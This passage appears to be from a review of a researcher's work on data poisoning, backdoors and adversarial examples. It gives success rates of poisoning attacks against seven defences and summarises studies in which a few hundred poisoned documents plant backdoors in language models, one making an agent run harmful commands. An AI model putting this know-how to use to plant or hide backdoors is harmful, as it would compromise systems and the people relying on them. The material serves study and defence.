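| GDP, backdoor | 35.28% | 47.71% |

These are averages over ten randomly chosen pairs, so 70% versus 20% may mean seven successes versus two. Souri and colleagues give no margins of error. If the backdoor results varied as much between runs as those in *Sleeper Agent*, each average would have a standard error of about nine points. GDP did better than *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent* in every direct comparison in the paper, so the improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

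Generating the base samples with GDP roughly halved the number of poisons needed for a backdoor attack. In its original tests, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded about 50% of the time with 100 poisons, and GDP came close to that with 50. With 25 poisons, GDP slightly outperformed *Sleeper Agent* with 50. GDP was still much weaker with 50 poisons than *Sleeper Agent* was with 500.

GDP also kept its lead under tighter bounds, though success rates were low. With 50 poisons and a bound of 8, its backdoor worked 12.89% of the time, compared with 6.91% for *Sleeper Agent*. The generated pictures also helped older attacks, raising the success rate of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack from 1.54% to 17.58% when the victim fine-tuned an existing network.

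On ImageNet, 100 poisons are about 0.008% of the training set. With a bound of 16, GDP made the network misclassify a chosen photograph in 80% of trials, compared with 20% for *Witches' Brew*. With a bound of 8, the figures were 50% and 10%. The backdoor worked 14% of the time, compared with 3.5% for *Sleeper Agent*.

Clean data does not always dilute a poison, which may help explain how 100 pictures can have an effect among more than a million. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a small network learned to read handwritten digits from data that included 500 pictures with a white patch and the false label "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the same digits without the patch raised the rate at which it misread other patched digits as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. The contrast probably helped the network connect the false label with the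 patch instead of the digits. Those poisons had wrong labels and a visible trigger, so the effect may not occur with GDP.

In these black-box tests, GDP outperformed *Sleeper Agent* by a wide margin only when the victim network closely resembled the surrogate. Souri and colleagues made 50 poisons using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and tested them on other architectures. The backdoor's success rate was 39.64% on ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same design, compared with 15.74% for *Sleeper Agent*. The rates were 12.62% and 11.20% on VGG11, and 13.24% and 9.20% on MobileNetV2. Poisons made on an ensemble of six networks worked 19.37% of the time on average, even though the ensemble included all three victim architectures.

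To check that the pictures were clean-label, Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated pictures and 500 real CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes, without telling them which were which. The participants classified 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the real ones correctly. This is good evidence that the diffusion model produces pictures that match their labels. But the participants saw the base samples, before the attacker changed any pixels to make the finished poisons. They also had to name the object, which is easier than spotting a tampered picture.

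### Seven defences

Souri and colleagues write that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. Their results for the backdoor with 50 poisons on CIFAR-10 do not support such a strong claim:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| STRIP | 39.21% | 91.96% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 29.89% | 82.52% |
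| Differentially private training | 27.65% | 91.47% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 27.56% | 89.95% |
| Mixup | 24.40% | 91.66% |
| Spectral Signatures | 16.21% | 90.13% |

Only Neural Cleanse had no effect. Spectral Signatures cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds and lowered accuracy by two points. Mixup, which is simple to add to ordinary training, cut the success rate almost in half and lowered accuracy by half a point.

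The claim is true only in the sense that no defence stopped the attack completely. Souri and colleagues adjusted the defences to keep ordinary accuracy high, and they acknowledge that stronger settings can weaken the attack much further but reduce that accuracy more. For attacks on a single photograph, they tested three defences, which reduced the success rate from 70% to between 40% and 50%. This result supports their claim better, although it again comes from only about ten pairs of classes.

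### Cost, data and funding

Unlike *Sleeper Agent*, GDP requires the attacker to have a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's. Training one takes a lot of computing power and all or much of the victim's training set. Souri and colleagues instead used ready-made diffusion models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran everything on one graphics card. An attacker who wanted to poison a company's private collection of web pictures would seldom have such a model or the data to train it.

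Guided generation is also slow, and the attacker throws away many of the results. Souri and colleagues suggest using a general text-to-image model instead, which would remove the need for the victim's data, but they did not test this.

The funders again included DARPA's GARD programme, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and Capital One. Amazon and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports research on risks from advanced AI, also contributed.

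### Small numbers of poisons in language models

Small numbers of poisons can matter for today's language models too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, every model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. These attackers had more freedom than Souri's, because they could write whatever they liked and include the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic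 Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run a harmful command, did survive. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents, the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With a different trigger, success fell from 20% at the same share to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, though these results come from single training runs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that an attacker would have to post comments on 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. A few hundred documents are enough for a simple backdoor, but there is little evidence yet that so few can reliably plant a harmful one that lasts.

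## Defences, model evaluation and the move to Samsung, 2022–2026

Only three of the fifteen publications on Souri's CV are about poisoning or backdoors. Several others deal with adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker alters slightly to fool a trained model. This attacker doesn't alter the training data or plant a trigger, but has to work out a new change for each picture.

### Training on attacked pictures

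Souri was the third author of two papers on adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples. The training program attacks the network while it is still learning. For each picture *x<sub>i</sub>*, it looks for the change *δ<sub>i</sub>*, within a bound *ε*, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

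Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find the change. It repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the bound. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and it protects best against the kind of attack used in training.

Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, trained two networks side by side. Each learns to give the correct label to pictures altered to fool it. It also learns to match the other network's scores for the unaltered versions, which carry more information than a label because they show, for example, that a certain cat looks a little like a dog. The total loss is

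$$(1-\alpha)(A_1+A_2)+\alpha(K_1+K_2),$$

where *A* measures each network's error against the correct labels and *K* measures how far its scores are from the other network's. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.6.

With ResNet-18 and a bound of 8, ordinary adversarial training gave 49.5% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The better of the two mutually trained networks reached 57.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.2%, compared with 84.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gain was only about two percentage points. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to PGD, which Liu and colleagues had used in training.

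They also trained a generalist network using three specialists, each trained to resist changes measured in a different way. The generalist classified 48.0% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each picture. This was 13.1 percentage points better than the same strategy without specialists, but an existing method had already reached 47.0%.

Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, wanted a network that would also resist attacks it had not met in training. They used a flow model *G*, a neural network that can turn a list of numbers into a picture and recover the list exactly. Small changes to the list alter the picture's content more naturally than pixel noise does. Their attack changes both the list and the pixels:

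$$x' = G\big(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda\big)+\delta .$$

Lau and colleagues also trained on blends of two pictures, blending the pictures first and then attacking the blend. An earlier method attacked the two pictures separately before blending them, which may not produce the most harmful change to the blend.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and the last column averages accuracy on unaltered pictures and under six attacks.

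| Training method | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Elastic warping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.15% | 44.71% | 45.16% | 45.01% |
| TRADES, an earlier method | 82.86% | 48.87% | 54.73% | 49.13% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 83.16% | 47.58% | 59.74% | 49.25% |

The new method was clearly better than ordinary adversarial training but roughly equal to TRADES, which did better against four of the six attacks, including the one Lau and colleagues had invented. Their attack may be more useful as an addition to existing methods. When they used it in TRADES training, accuracy under warping rose by almost four points and accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed.

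Their method also beat every rival against all ten attacks on a set of larger images. But an image generator had redrawn all of those images, so the result is weaker evidence of how the method performs on ordinary photographs.

DARPA's GARD programme funded both papers, as it did *Sleeper Agent*. The journal versions appeared in 2022 and 2023.

### Recognising the attack from the picture

Souri was first author, with Khorramshahi and other colleagues, of *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), which examined whether different attack algorithms leave recognisable traces. They tested five attacks: PGD, two versions of Carlini–Wagner, an attack that confines its changes to a patch, and DeepFool, which looks for a short route across the boundary between two classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort pictures into six groups, one for each attack and one for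 untouched pictures. The conference version appeared in 2024 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference.

With only the image as input, the network was 57.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and recognised just 12% of the untouched images. Adding the attacker's exact changes to the input raised its accuracy to 94.2%.

A real defender never has those changes, so Souri and his co-authors trained a second network to estimate the original picture. Subtracting the estimate from the altered picture leaves a residual. If an attacker raises a pixel from 120 to 126 and the network estimates the original as 121, the residual is 5, close to the true change of 6. With the residuals, recognition was again 94.2% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied set with 200 classes, it was 85.5%, compared with 59.4% from the picture alone.

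Part of the second network's training rewarded it for residuals that made the attack easier to identify, so the match on CIFAR-10 does not show that the residuals were accurate copies of the attacker's changes. On Tiny ImageNet, DeepFool was identified even more often from the residuals (75.3% of the time) than from the true changes (64.0%).

PGD was easy to recognise on both datasets. The two Carlini–Wagner attacks were the hardest to recognise on Tiny ImageNet, at 66.3% and 57.7%. Another group's paper, *PRAT* (2023), reports a similar difficulty. Its classifier most often confused Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and NewtonFool, which make nearly invisible changes tailored to each picture.

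Reconstruction by the second network also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the PGD-altered CIFAR-10 pictures from 2.1% to 90.9%. Souri and colleagues write that they did not intend their methods as defensive tools, although this result looks promising. The attacks in these tests targeted only the original classifiers, and an attacker who knew about the reconstruction step might find changes that survive it. The recogniser also has no category for an unfamiliar attack.

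The paper's other experiment measured which parts of a victim network each attack affected. PGD mostly affected the last layers and DeepFool the earlier ones, while one version of Carlini–Wagner affected almost every layer. Souri and his co-authors concluded that researchers should compare attacks by these effects as well as by success rates.

### Comparing pretrained networks

Souri also worked on transfer learning. According to his home page, he co-wrote *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) with Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun. Their method uses a pretrained network to estimate which parameter values are likely to be good, and favours those values throughout training on the new task. Most developers use the pretrained network only as a starting point.

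In a larger project, *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared publicly available pretrained networks to help developers choose between them. These networks, called backbones, extract features from an image for a smaller, task-specific part to use. Goldblum and Souri were joint first authors. The study took more than 1,500 training runs and 127,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or over 14 years on a single processor.

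The tasks included classifying everyday, medical and satellite images, finding and outlining objects, and retrieving similar pictures. Some tests used images unlike the training data, such as sketches. To combine results measured on different scales, they converted each score *x* into

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where *μ* is the average score of all the backbones in that test and *σ* is the standard deviation. A backbone with 84% accuracy, in a test where the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 2 points, gets a *z* of 2.

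ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-21k, came first overall. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and ImageNet-21k is a much larger labelled collection than standard ImageNet. The next two models, SwinV2-Base and a version of CLIP, were transformers, which compare different parts of an image with one another. SwinV2-Base was also trained on labelled images, while CLIP learns from images with captions.

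This was surprising in 2023, when many researchers favoured transformers and self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. But the models trained on labelled images had often been trained on more images. When Goldblum and colleagues compared models trained on similar amounts of data, those trained without labels or with captions did better at classification and retrieval. Models trained on labelled images were still clearly better at finding and outlining objects.

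The study also left out every backbone larger than ConvNeXt-Base, except the Stable Diffusion image generator. Transformers gained more from scale than convolutional networks did. The rank correlation between performance and the amount of training data was 0.72 for plain transformers and 0.33 for convolutional networks. The authors warned that transformers might outperform convolutional networks at larger sizes. The ranking is therefore a guide to the moderately sized models available in 2023, and developers choosing a backbone now would need a new comparison.

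They also attacked the backbones with PGD. Where they had both self-supervised and supervised versions of an architecture, the self-supervised version resisted the attacks better. Plain transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

A backbone that did well on one task usually did well on the others, with correlations typically above 0.8. This is convenient for developers, but it could also help someone poison their data. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues works best when the attacker knows which pretrained network the victim uses, which is easier to guess if most developers choose the same few.

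### From Ping An to Samsung

From May to November 2023, Souri was a research intern at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Ping An Technology, part of the Chinese insurance group Ping An. According to his CV, he built diffusion models that combined video, audio and text to generate realistic talking heads for a "virtual being" project. His GDP attack, which also uses diffusion models, appeared as a preprint about four months after the internship ended.

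In September 2024, Souri announced on his home page that he had defended his dissertation and joined Samsung Research America as a senior AI researcher. He does not give the dissertation's title there or in his CV. He describes his work at Samsung as multimodal understanding, editing and generation for edge devices. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Edge devices, such as phones, have to run these models with limited memory and power.

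He last updated the home page that same month, so it is weak evidence of what he does in late 2026. In June 2026, his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still gave Johns Hopkins as his organisation, and the newest paper listed there was GDP.

The bibliographies dblp (in a copy saved in November 2025) and ML Anthology (in July 2026) listed nothing by him later than 2024. This does not prove that he has stopped publishing. ML Anthology lists only six different papers by him, fewer than half the number on his CV, and company researchers often do work that they never publish.

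### Should researchers publish attacks?

Souri's CV lists "Responsible and Safe AI" first among his research interests, followed by AI security and fairness. By September 2024, he was describing his main research as multimodal and generative AI, with poisoning and adversarial robustness among his earlier subjects. There is no known essay, interview or policy statement on AI risk by Souri alone.

In a short statement in *Sleeper Agent*, Souri and his four co-authors acknowledge that the attack "could be used to stealthily compromise security-critical systems". They hope that exposing the danger will lead to stronger defences and make developers more careful. They also released the code.

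Releasing code can also help attackers, because running a finished program takes much less skill than building one from a paper. Souri and his co-authors released their code when, by their own account, no defence reliably stopped the attack without a large loss of accuracy. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker time to fix it before they publish. That would have been difficult here, because the weakness affects anyone who trains a classifier on pictures from strangers, and no single company could fix it.

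Later research gives some support to both sides. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* used the original *Sleeper Agent* code to show that its defence worked against the attack, and found that the attack can fail when the training settings change. Both results are useful to developers, but Yang and colleagues used *Sleeper Agent* as a benchmark for a faster and stronger attack.

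Releasing the code probably helped defenders more than attackers. Gradient matching was already public, so a skilled attacker had much of the method. The code works best when the user knows the victim's data and training settings. Researchers have this knowledge in their own experiments, but outsiders usually lack it. The case for releasing code is weaker for an attack like Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, which needs no surrogate model.
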